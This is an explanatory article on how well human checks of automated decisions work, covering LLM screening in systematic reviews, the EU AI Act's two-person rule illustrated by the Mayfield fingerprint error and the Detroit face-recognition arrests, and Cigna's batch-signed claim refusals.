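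A model that replaces one of two screeners also has to find the studies that the remaining person misses. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) measured this in a review of how people interpret each other's gaze. Three screeners each went through the same 1,131 records: the lead reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and a team of four trained students who divided the work. Each found 82% or 83% of the 316 studies that proved eligible. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how many of the eligible studies missed by the first screener were found by the second.

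| First screener | Second screener | Missed by the first | Found by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | Student team | 54 | 48 (89%) |
| Lead reviewer | GPT-5.4 | 54 | 45 (83%) |
| Student team | GPT-5.4 | 56 | 36 (64%) |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, run again | 55 | 15 (27%) |

The lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 together found 97.2% of the eligible studies, almost as many as the lead reviewer and the students (98.1%). Both pairs sent about 650 records on for full reading, more than half of which turned out to be ineligible. The lead reviewer spent nearly 20 hours screening, whereas running GPT-5.4 took a person 12 to 24 minutes.

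Running the model twice was a poor substitute for a second screener, because the model mostly repeated its mistakes. The two runs still disagreed about 94 records, so a reviewer who runs a model once gets a partly arbitrary list. GPT-5.4 found only 67% of the eligible studies when the researchers gave it all the records in one file instead of in batches of about 100.

The true sensitivities are probably lower, because the researchers read a record's full text only if the lead reviewer, the students, GPT-5.4 or one of Google's Gemini models had kept it. All four had rejected another 209 records. A later run of GPT-5.4 picked out 13 of these, and two of those 13 seemed to need a full reading. The lead reviewer also made all the final eligibility decisions, which may have favoured the pairs that included her.

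### Whether the models had seen the answers

A language model may do well on a published review because its training data included the review and its list of studies. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, compare this to a medical student who scores 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper. The concern applies to otto-SR because its makers tested it on existing reviews. Memory of those reviews can't explain how otto-SR found eligible studies they did not include, but it may have raised the tool's sensitivity for the studies they did include.

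Figalová and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the models during a new review, before anyone had decided which studies were eligible. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested models on two published reviews and others still under way. The two most sensitive models found at least 90% of the relevant studies in every review, so good results do not depend entirely on leaked answers.

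Researchers can also leak answers to the model by adjusting their instructions until it does well on the test records. The simplest protection is to set those records aside before adjusting the instructions. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 440 tests from 229 studies and found no report of this step for 99.8% of the tests. Some researchers may have done it without saying so, but for now a review team has good reason to expect worse performance than the published figures.

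### Extracting data and judging bias

The case for using AI as a second data extractor is stronger, because people are bad at this task and the answers are easy to check. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to half of the data that people extract contain errors, depending on their experience and the topic. Otto-SR extracted 93.1% of 4,495 data points correctly, compared with 79.7% for the human researchers.

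Checking the AI's work still takes time. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, people needed an average of 36 minutes per extraction. ChatGPT took 27 seconds, but a person then spent 13 minutes reviewing its work. In one of the two reviews tested, ChatGPT agreed with the human extractor on about 90% of study and participant details but only 77.5% of statistical results, which determine a review's conclusion.

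Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues found in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* that two AI tools had invented 4% of the data. They propose that one person and an AI extract the data separately, and that a second person compare the results and settle any differences. This is a sensible use of the second person, because an invented number will rarely match the one a human copied from the paper.

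Judgements of bias are harder to check because the paper may not contain a single right answer. Otto-SR's judgements agreed almost perfectly with human ones for randomised trials (0.98 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement) but less well for studies of diagnostic tests (0.74). A reviewer who sees the AI's judgement first may also be persuaded by its reasons, as doctors sometimes are, so she should write down her own judgement before seeing the AI's.

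### Four ways to screen 5,000 abstracts

Suppose a search returns 5,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant. Each human screener keeps 87 of the relevant abstracts, roughly as in Gartlehner's trial, and 5% of the irrelevant ones. The AI keeps 90 of the relevant abstracts and 10% of the irrelevant ones. The screeners' mistakes are independent, and when two screeners disagree, another person decides correctly 90% of the time. All these figures except the 87 are invented.

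The first three rows compare ways of having two screeners. The last row shows a common shortcut in which a person looks only at what the AI has kept.

| Workflow | Abstracts people read, counting repeats | Relevant studies lost | Lost without any person reading the abstract | Irrelevant papers to read in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans, disagreements settled by a person | 10,490 | 4 | 0 | 59 |
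| One human and the AI, disagreements settled by a person | 5,710 | 3 | 0 | 93 |
| AI first, one human checks its exclusions | 4,420 | 1 | 0 | 710 |
| AI first, one human checks its inclusions | 580 | 22 | 10 | 25 |

Replacing one of the two human screeners with the AI nearly halves the reading and loses no more studies than using two humans. In each of the first two workflows, the arbiter rejected about two of the lost studies after a screener had wanted to keep them. Figalová and colleagues avoided such losses by keeping every record that either screener wanted, which meant reading more papers in full.

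The third workflow seems to lose the fewest studies, but this assumes that the human checks the AI's exclusions as carefully as she would screen new abstracts. Only one in 442 of those exclusions is relevant, and she knows that the AI has rejected them all. NHS readers found about four in ten of the cancers that their AI had left unmarked. If she caught relevant studies at that rate, she would find four of the ten and the review would lose six, more than with two human screeners.

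It would also create more work than it saves. Compared with using one human and the AI, reviewers would read about 1,290 fewer abstracts but about 620 more full papers. At a minute per abstract, the lead reviewer's speed in the gaze study, this saves time only if a full paper takes no more than about two minutes to assess. The AI's wrong inclusions are discovered when someone reads the full papers, but this protection would disappear if an AI assessed those too.

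The AI rejects the ten relevant studies in the last row, so the human screener never sees them, and nothing in the finished review shows that they existed. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* concludes that this arrangement is fully reliable only if the AI has perfect sensitivity.

### What Cochrane and its partners require

Four organisations that set standards for reviews published a joint position statement in October 2025 (Flemyng and colleagues, 2025). They are Cochrane (health care), the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (a health research organisation in Adelaide) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under the statement, review authors remain responsible for the whole review and may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour. They must use it with human oversight and report any AI that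 makes or suggests a judgement, including the tool's version, purpose and limitations, and the evidence that it works. The organisations also suggest using AI as a second screener for reviews that would otherwise have only one.

The four organisations support RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of guidance papers that distinguishes verification from validation. As Cochrane explains, verification typically means that a person reads the AI's entire output and corrects it where necessary. Validation means that the authors test the AI within their own review, and may then use its output if it performs well enough, for example as well as a human. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, sort the tasks as follows:

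- Verification: formulating the question, drafting text and translating search queries between databases.
- Validation: screening, data extraction and assessing the quality of studies.

A person must therefore read every sentence an AI drafts, but an AI that passes its test may reject abstracts without a person reading them. The rule is looser for abstracts, even though a missing study is harder to notice than a bad sentence, because a person who verified every exclusion would have to read nearly all the abstracts. Flemyng confirms in *Right tool, right job* that authors meet the requirement for human oversight if they take responsibility for their tool, justify it and report it. Oversight in this sense does not require a person to check each decision.

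Cochrane's group for rapid reviews, which use shortcuts to produce answers quickly, is stricter. Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues write for the group that review authors must not fully automate any step and that a person must verify all AI outputs. They suggest that an AI re-examine the abstracts a lone reviewer has excluded. In the invented example, it would return only about 480 abstracts to her, including 12 of the 13 relevant ones she had missed.

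Validating the AI takes a large sample because relevant studies are rare. If the review team tested it on 500 of the 5,000 abstracts, the sample would contain about ten relevant ones. Even if the AI found all ten, its true sensitivity could be as low as 74%. To rule out a sensitivity below 95%, the team would need the AI to find 59 out of 59 relevant abstracts, which would take a sample of about 2,950. Two people should screen that sample, since one would miss some relevant studies. Validation would therefore cancel most of the work saved in a review of this size, but only a small part of it in a review of 50,000 abstracts.

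RAISE does not define how well an AI tool must perform, and Flemyng acknowledges that there is no consensus. Cochrane has had to choose its own limits for CESAR, a study that compares AI tools with human reviewers across about 15 Cochrane reviews, with results expected in late 2026. It will drop a screening tool whose sensitivity is below 80%, or whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely below 95%. The second limit in effect requires an AI to come close to the standard of two people. A lone human would fail it, because the interval for single screening in Gartlehner's trial ended at 91.2%.

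Two careful screeners can both reject a relevant study because its abstract is badly written. Review authors can recover some of these studies by searching the reference lists of the papers they have kept. This check doesn't rely on the abstract, so it can find studies that the humans and the AI both missed.

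## Face and fingerprint matches: the European two-person rule

None of the medical rules described so far requires a second professional to check what a doctor has accepted from an AI. The European Union's AI Act does require two people to check the output of one kind of AI: systems that identify people, typically from a distance, by their faces, fingerprints or other physical traits. From December 2027, an organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two people have verified it, although European or national law can exempt the police. Fingerprint laboratories required a second examiner's check long before the Act, so the ways such checks can fail are well documented.

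### How a search finds look-alikes

When police have a fingerprint from a crime scene but no suspect, an examiner marks the places where its ridges end or split. Software scores each print in a database for similarity to those marks and lists the highest-scoring prints. Face-recognition software converts photographs into sets of numbers and ranks people by how close their numbers are to those of the person sought. In both cases, a human has to decide whether anyone on the list is the person sought, who may not be in the database.

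A large database makes coincidences likely. In an invented example, one stranger in ten million has a fingerprint similar enough to the one from the crime scene to fool an examiner. If detectives find a suspect through witnesses and then compare his print, the risk of an unlucky resemblance is one in ten million. If they search 47 million people instead, they can expect the database to contain about 4.7 such strangers, and the chance that it contains at least one is

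1 − e^(−4.7) ≈ 99%

A good search will put those strangers near the top of the list. Weaker software might return people whose prints are obviously different, and an examiner would reject them at a glance. Better software should reduce total mistakes, because it more often ranks the right person first when he is in the database. But when he isn't, it returns the people who resemble him most. In the formula for a second check, e falls, but c1 and c2 may fall too, because the remaining errors are harder to see.

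The US Department of Justice's inspector general reached a similar conclusion after investigating an FBI mistake. *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes* describes a search of a huge database as designed to find the prints most likely to confuse an examiner. An expert who had spent 14 years on a certification board told investigators that he had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications there, and that all but one involved candidates from a computer search. He did not say how many correct identifications also began with a computer search, so his figures don't give an error rate, but they are consistent with the arithmetic.

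### The Mayfield error

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent the FBI digital images of fingerprints from the investigation. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, searched databases covering more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates for a print from the bag, and Green decided that the fourth candidate had left it.

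The print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. It was on file because police had arrested him as a teenager on a charge that was later dismissed. Following the laboratory's normal practice, Green then stopped comparing the other candidates on the list.

FBI policy required a second examiner to verify the identification. Several other people also looked at the prints or the report:

| Who looked | What they had to go on | Result |
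|---|---|---|
| Michael Wieners, unit chief | Green's view that he might have a match | Said the comparison looked good |
| John Massey, the official verifier | The prints, and the knowledge that a colleague had made an identification | Confirmed it |
| Two colleagues, informally | The two prints side by side | Noticed differences but ran out of time |
| Another unit chief | Green's finished report | Checked its format, not the match |
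| Spanish police | The FBI's identification and Mayfield's prints | Reported a negative result |
| Kenneth Moses, an expert appointed by the court | The FBI's identification and the prints | Agreed with the FBI |

The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock and arrested him on May 6 as a material witness. On May 19, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. A judge released Mayfield the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologised, as the DOJ Office of the Inspector General recounts.

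Mayfield's print was unusually similar to Daoud's. Green had charted 15 features that the crime-scene print and Mayfield's seemed to share, and FBI examiners later used ten of the same features to identify Daoud. The inspector general found no published case in which prints from different people shared more than eight or nine such features.

The other five features had no counterpart in Daoud's print. They were blurred or ambiguous in the print from the bag, and none was among the seven that Green had marked before he saw Mayfield's print. The inspector general concluded that the FBI's examiners had let Mayfield's clear print influence how they read the unclear one, and called this circular reasoning. A verifier who starts with both prints and a colleague's conclusion can easily make the same mistake.

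### How much the verifiers' knowledge mattered

A panel of outside experts told the FBI that knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General was more cautious, repeating in *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) that it had found too little evidence to say that the verification procedures contributed to the error, particularly because three FBI examiners and the court's expert had all identified Mayfield.

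Those four opinions are weaker evidence than they seem, because everyone after Green knew that someone else had already seen a match. Moses said later that at a certain point his mind had "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". The Spanish police also knew about the earlier match, but they disagreed with it. That may have been easier for them because they worked for another organisation and did not have to contradict a supervisor. The resemblance might still have fooled an examiner who did not know about the earlier match, but nobody can now rerun the check.

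Other evidence also suggested that the FBI's verifications had little effect. Wieners told investigators that he had not had to settle a single dispute between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. Examiners may have been careful because they knew someone would check their work. But a verifier who refused to agree would have implied that a colleague had made an error. Examiners could choose their own verifiers at the time, and if one declined, a supervisor could find another without recording the refusal.

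### Blind checks at the FBI

The FBI changed its procedures over the next seven years. It also began reviewing the cases of prisoners awaiting execution whom an FBI fingerprint identification might have helped to convict, according to the DOJ's *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses*.

Examiners must now analyse a crime-scene print and record its features before looking at any known print. If they notice another feature during the comparison, they mark it on a separate photograph so that a reviewer can see which features they found only after seeing a known print. These steps address the circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

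The 2011 review describes two kinds of verification. In the ordinary kind, a supervisor chooses the verifier, who knows the first examiner's conclusion but has to examine unmarked photographs and document her own reasoning. For the riskiest identifications, where the case rests on a single identified print, as it did with Mayfield, a third examiner also checks the print blind.

To keep the check blind, the FBI chooses a verifier from a different team and provides photographs instead of screen images from the database search. It also sends blind verifiers some prints that the first examiner excluded or found inconclusive, so that they can't assume every package contains a match. Examiners told the inspector general that they could not guess what the first examiner had concluded.

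An internal review team had proposed adding decoy prints to the packages, but the FBI found realistic decoys too slow to prepare. The FBI's procedure for disagreements is less independent. The two examiners exchange notes and try to resolve their differences, and if they can't, managers decide. The inspector general had wanted new examiners to look at disputed prints, so that one examiner could not talk the other into agreeing. Still, every examiner interviewed for the 2011 review had been involved in at least a few disagreements, which is a healthier sign than thousands of identifications without one.

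### Fingerprint examiners under test

In the best-known test of fingerprint examiners' accuracy, published by Ulery and colleagues in 2011, 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. They wrongly declared a match in about 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different people (six mistakes) and wrongly excluded a match in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same person.

No two examiners made the same wrong identification, so an independent second examiner would have caught all six errors. Independent re-examination would also have caught most of the wrong exclusions. If mistakes were fully independent, two examiners would both declare the same false match about once in a million comparisons. That estimate is far too low for prints as similar as Mayfield's and Daoud's, because a resemblance that misleads one examiner can also mislead the next. Six mistakes are too few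 to show how often two examiners make the same one.

A false-match rate of 0.1% is less reassuring when an examiner works through a long list. If each of 20 wrong candidates carried that risk, the chance of at least one false match would be about 2%. The different-person pairs in the test were probably about as hard to tell apart as those on a real list, because the researchers used database searches to help choose them. But the examiners knew they were being tested, which may have made them more careful.

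Two smaller experiments by Itiel Dror and colleagues suggest how knowing an earlier answer affects examiners. In 2006 they gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match years before, and said it was the pair from the Mayfield case. Four no longer called their pair a match. In 2012 the researchers changed the order of candidates on lists that 23 examiners used in their normal work. False identifications were more common near the top of the list, and examiners made some of them even when the right print was further down.

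An organisation could therefore make even the first check more independent by shuffling the candidates and hiding their scores. Checking would take somewhat longer, because examiners could no longer start with the likeliest candidate.

### Choosing a face from a list

People are much worse at matching unfamiliar faces. White and colleagues tested this in 2015 with software that the Australian passport office used to detect fraudulent applications. Participants saw a photograph and eight candidates chosen by the software, and decided whether the person was among them. They were wrong more than half the time with photographs of adults, and even more often with photographs of children.

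Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, perhaps because an officer who approves the wrong face rarely learns of it. A group of specialist facial examiners, who had more training and experience, did better by about 20 percentage points. Employers would get a more useful second check by testing people and selecting the most accurate than by assigning whoever has used the software longest.

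Telling reviewers the computer's answer also changes theirs. Howard and colleagues reported in 2020 that volunteers rated pairs of faces as more alike when the pairs were labelled as the same person, and less alike when they were labelled as different people. The effect was about the same whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a human. The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before calling two faces a match, but did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones.

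This kind of bias is hard to cure by asking people to concentrate, because they are already looking carefully. It also pushes both members of a pair in the same direction. In an invented example, a reviewer accepts 30 of 100 wrong candidates. An equally good colleague who doesn't know the first decision, and whose mistakes are independent, accepts nine of those 30. If seeing the word "match" makes her accept 60% of them, she accepts 18. Each of the 18 then carries two signatures, which a detective may reasonably take as a sign that the match is reliable.

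### The arrests in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018, and held him for about 30 hours. He had not been at the shop during the theft. The Michigan State Police had searched a database with a blurred still from the shop's security video, and the software had returned his old driving-licence photograph. A detective put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor. She picked Williams out, although she had seen the thief only in the same video.

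The line-up added almost no new information, although it looked like a second human check. The software had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then picked him for the same reason. She would probably have picked him whether he was guilty or just a close look-alike.

Detroit had no detailed policy on face recognition when the state police ran that search. In September 2019, the city's police commissioners approved one that limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions. An examiner who found a likely candidate needed another examiner and then a supervisor to agree before a detective received the name. The policy described the result as an investigative lead, which could not justify an arrest by itself. As written, the policy was stricter than the European rule because it required three people to approve a match.

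The policy did not prevent the arrest of Porcha Woodruff in February 2023 for robbery and carjacking. Face recognition had led detectives to an old police photograph of her, and the victim picked it out of a line-up. She was eight months pregnant when officers came to her door, and nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Even if the examiners and their supervisor had followed the policy, they were judging only whether two faces looked alike. Detectives arrested Woodruff because they treated the line-up as separate evidence from the face match.

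Police had wrongly arrested another man, Michael Oliver, in 2019 over a stolen phone, although he had tattoos on his arms and the man in the video did not. In his case too, someone with no expertise in faces would have caught the mistake by comparing him with the video.

Williams sued, and Detroit agreed to new rules in a settlement in June 2024. Police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face-recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. Before they put a candidate in a line-up, they need independent, reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit the cases since 2017 in which it used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

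The settlement relies more on a different kind of evidence, such as a phone record or a fingerprint, than on another look at the face. This protects better against look-alikes, because an innocent person who resembles the thief is unlikely to have also been near the shop. But detectives decide what counts as independent evidence, and they may overrate weak evidence when they already have a suspect.

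### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of AI that it classes as high-risk to design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text). Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it.

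The article also refers to automation bias by name. A maker must supply the system in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They identify several weaknesses:

- Awareness is not the same as resistance. A maker might comply by adding a warning, and in experiments warnings have reduced automation bias without eliminating it.
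- The duty falls on the maker, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, where workload and management also affect it. That organisation has a separate duty to appoint competent overseers.
- A regulator would struggle to prove that automation bias caused a decision, since there is often no agreed right answer to compare it with.

They propose that technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. This would be more useful if the standards also called for organisations to measure how many planted errors their reviewers catch. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) similarly recommends a "forced error" mode, which produces deliberate mistakes to test whether the people who will use a system notice them. It would allow this only in testing and training, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real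 one.

Paragraph 5 of Article 14 adds the two-person rule for remote biometric identification. The user of the system may not take any action or decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. On an ordinary reading, "action" would include putting Williams's photograph in a line-up or placing Mayfield under surveillance, so both checks would have to come before either step.

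### Which searches the rule covers

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, define remote identification mainly by whether the person being identified takes an active part. Searching with a fingerprint left at a crime scene or a face from a burglary video counts as remote. Unlocking a phone does not count, nor does comparing a traveller's face with her passport photograph.

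The draft also excludes searches that use a suspect's police booking photograph, because the suspect takes part. This exclusion is hard to justify as far as errors are concerned. A booking photograph should lead to fewer mistakes than a poorer image from a ceiling camera, but a search of a large database can still return a look-alike.

The draft treats human oversight as something high-risk systems need, and adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of that class. The American rule on clinical software does almost the opposite, because software can be exempt from device regulation partly on the grounds that a doctor can review its reasoning.

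Police also need approval from a court or an independent authority for some searches. Under the draft, these include tracking a known suspect through video recordings, but not the first attempt to identify an unknown suspect. The searches that produced Mayfield's and Williams's names were first attempts of this kind. For such searches, the two-person rule would be one of the few safeguards that apply before police act on a name. The Act also forbids police to make a decision that harms someone's legal position based on the system's output alone, a rule similar to the one in the Detroit settlement.

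### Whether "separately" means blind

Paragraph 5 doesn't say whether the second person may know the first one's answer. "Separately" seems to rule out two people sitting at one screen and agreeing on a verdict. But to "confirm" an identification, a person must know that the system has made one, so the text can hardly require reviewers to be blind to the system's suggestion, though it could still require each to decide without knowing the other's answer.

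The Act's preamble suggests a weaker reading. Recital 73 allows the person who operates the system to be one of the two, and says it could be enough for the system's logs to record their separate verifications automatically. It also says the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. On this reading, an operator could click "confirm" and a colleague could see that before confirming the match herself.

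A court might reject such a procedure if the second person had plainly only copied the first. The rule is meant to prevent wrong identifications, and second inspectors in the Berlin experiments checked less when they knew that the first was reliable. Still, it is more likely that the Act requires two recorded judgements and allows them to be blind but does not require it. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) make the same point about the Act in general.

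Official guidance does not yet answer the question. AESIA tells organisations to have a procedure that ensures two people verify separately, but lets the organisations decide the steps. The Commission's draft covers only classification, and the Commission was preparing other guidelines on oversight in 2026. A European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness from the organisations that write such standards.

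A standard could make the checks blind with little extra effort. The software would hide the first person's verdict until the second had recorded hers, and would show her the candidates in random order without their scores. She would also receive some cases that the first person had rejected, as happens at the FBI.

The standard should also cover disagreements between the two examiners. Under paragraph 5, one refusal is enough to block action based on the identification. That protects innocent people, but a second examiner would sometimes reject a correct identification, since examiners in Ulery's test wrongly excluded 7.5% of true matches. Police could still look for other evidence, and a third examiner could settle the dispute without knowing which colleague had reached which conclusion.

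### A later start

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in July, moved the date for biometric systems to December 2, 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason was that the technical standards were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Commission had proposed tying the new date to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the member states insisted on a fixed date. The two-person rule should therefore apply from December 2027 even if the standard explaining it is unfinished.

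Some older systems will have longer to comply. If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Cooley also lists August 2, 2030, as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, authorities' existing systems had to comply by that date. If that is still the case, a police force could use a face-search system bought in 2027 for more than two years before the two-person rule applied to it.

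### The exemption for police and borders

The second part of paragraph 5 lifts the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law "considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate". Without such a law, the police still need two people. Paragraph 5 does not define "disproportionate" or require a substitute for the missing check. The rest of Article 14 still applies, including the clause on automation bias.

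The best argument for the exemption is urgency. If a station camera seems to recognise a man who police believe is about to attack passengers, people could die while officers wait for another trained reviewer. A small force may have nobody else on duty at night, and border guards may handle too many matches for two people to examine each one. Police also have to find other evidence before a court can convict anyone, so a wrong match may lead only to a few questions.

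Few of these reasons apply to the cases above. The FBI arrested Mayfield seven weeks after it identified him, and Detroit police arrested Williams more than a year after the theft. A half-hour blind check would not have delayed either investigation. The need for other evidence did not protect either man, because the supposed match shaped how officers saw that evidence. Wieners admitted that the FBI might have re-examined the fingerprint more sceptically if Mayfield had not been a Muslim who had once represented a convicted terrorist.

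The exemption can also produce odd results. The Commission's draft treats software that recognises public figures in a broadcaster's archive as remote biometric identification. Unless another exception applied, the broadcaster would need two people to confirm a politician's face before acting on the match. An exempt police force could act on a suspect's face after one person confirmed it, even though a wrongful arrest does much more harm than a mislabelled recording.

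The hours of checking needed to prevent one mistake depend on how often the first person is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a second check takes half an hour and catches half of the mistakes that reach it. A police force would then spend 1,000 hours to prevent one mistake if one identification in 1,000 is wrong, but 20 hours if one in 20 is wrong. The error rates in the tests suggest that fingerprints are closer to the first case and faces to the second. The argument that two checks are disproportionate is therefore weakest for face recognition, where people make the most mistakes.

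A narrower exemption would allow for emergencies and otherwise keep the rule. A national law could let an officer act on one verification when someone is in immediate danger, but require a second person to examine the match blind within a few hours if police are to keep holding the suspect. It could also require two people to verify the match before every planned arrest. Where border checks produce many matches, the law could require a second check only for those that would lead to detention or refusal of entry, and let a single officer resolve the rest by looking at the traveller's documents.

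## Refusals by insurers and public bodies: when a signature counts as review

A law can easily require a reviewer to sign a decision, but it is much harder to make the reviewer pay attention to the case. Europe's rule will require two people to examine a face match. In American health insurance, patients and insurers are in court over whether even one person examined a claim before a doctor signed the refusal.

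### Cigna's batches of refusals

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he was short of vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. The refusal letter carried the signature of a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that she had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

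She used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Its software compares claims with Cigna's list of accepted tests and treatments for each condition and flags the mismatches, and medical directors sign the refusals in batches. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if each claim had taken five minutes.

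Cigna disputes this account. In the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and say that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. Cigna also says that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and denies nobody care, because the review happens after treatment. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a statement in which the company said that most patients pay nothing extra when it refuses a claim, and that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Cigna (2025) repeated in its formal answer to the lawsuit that PxDx is not an algorithm.

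The doctor receives a machine's conclusion and decides whether to let it stand, just as a doctor does with software that reads mammograms, though a list of accepted pairs is much simpler than that software.

The doctors had little time even if the 1.2-second average is wrong. According to a company scorecard, van Terheyden's medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had worked eight hours every weekday and done nothing else, she would have had just under ten seconds for each. That is long enough to confirm that a code is missing from a list, but not to read a patient's record. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors never saw the records.

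On this account, human review in PxDx was a formality. The medical director had the authority to change the result, but she lacked the time and information to tell when she should. Because the software had already compared the codes, her review could add something only if she considered what the codes left out, such as the bone pain that led van Terheyden's doctor to order the test.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed PxDx, says in its defense that it identifies claims the company has a right to refuse, and that everyone gains when insurers don't pay for unneeded care. If the list is right, reading each file would add cost and change few results. That is a reasonable argument for testing the list thoroughly, but it doesn't explain what the doctor's signature is for.

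Cost helps to explain the batch signing. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, with a nurse and a doctor reviewing the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna paid many small claims instead. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Ordinary reviews would have cost more than that, but batch signing made the refusals profitable, and Cigna added the test.

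### What the court has decided so far

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd found that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide, even if a medical director "pushes the button". California law also allows only licensed professionals to refuse care on these grounds, and he reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

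Cigna won on other points. Drozd dismissed every claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified terms in their plans that covered their treatment. He also ruled that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx, because they had offered no evidence against Cigna's statement that it had not used the system on their claims.

By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed that the plaintiffs apply in October to represent a larger group of patients, with the last arguments on that question due in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. Amy Snyder and others are pursuing a similar case in Connecticut.

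### Laws that require a person only for a refusal

California tightened its rules while the case was pending. *California SB 1120* (AGORA, 2024), which took effect in January 2025, covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer could not easily avoid it by arguing that its system is not AI. These tools may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or a health professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. An insurer can approve a request without a physician.

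RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), an overview for the insurance industry, counts more than a dozen states with rules on AI in coverage decisions, including seven that passed laws in 2026. The table compares some of these states' rules with WISeR, a federal Medicare pilot.

| Rule | Who must decide on a refusal | What the reviewer or software must consider | How officials can test compliance |
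|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Licensed physician or competent health professional | Treating doctor's recommendation, patient's history and circumstances | Inspections, periodic surveys, fines |
| Texas SB 815 | A person, because software may not decide even in part | The ban concerns the software's role | Audits by the insurance commissioner |
| Iowa HF 2635 | Qualified reviewer or clinical peer | Must give the reasons and criteria in writing | Written attestation of the reviewer's qualifications |
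| Washington SB 5395 | Licensed physician or health professional | AI may not be the sole means of refusing | Annual reports on refusals that AI assisted |
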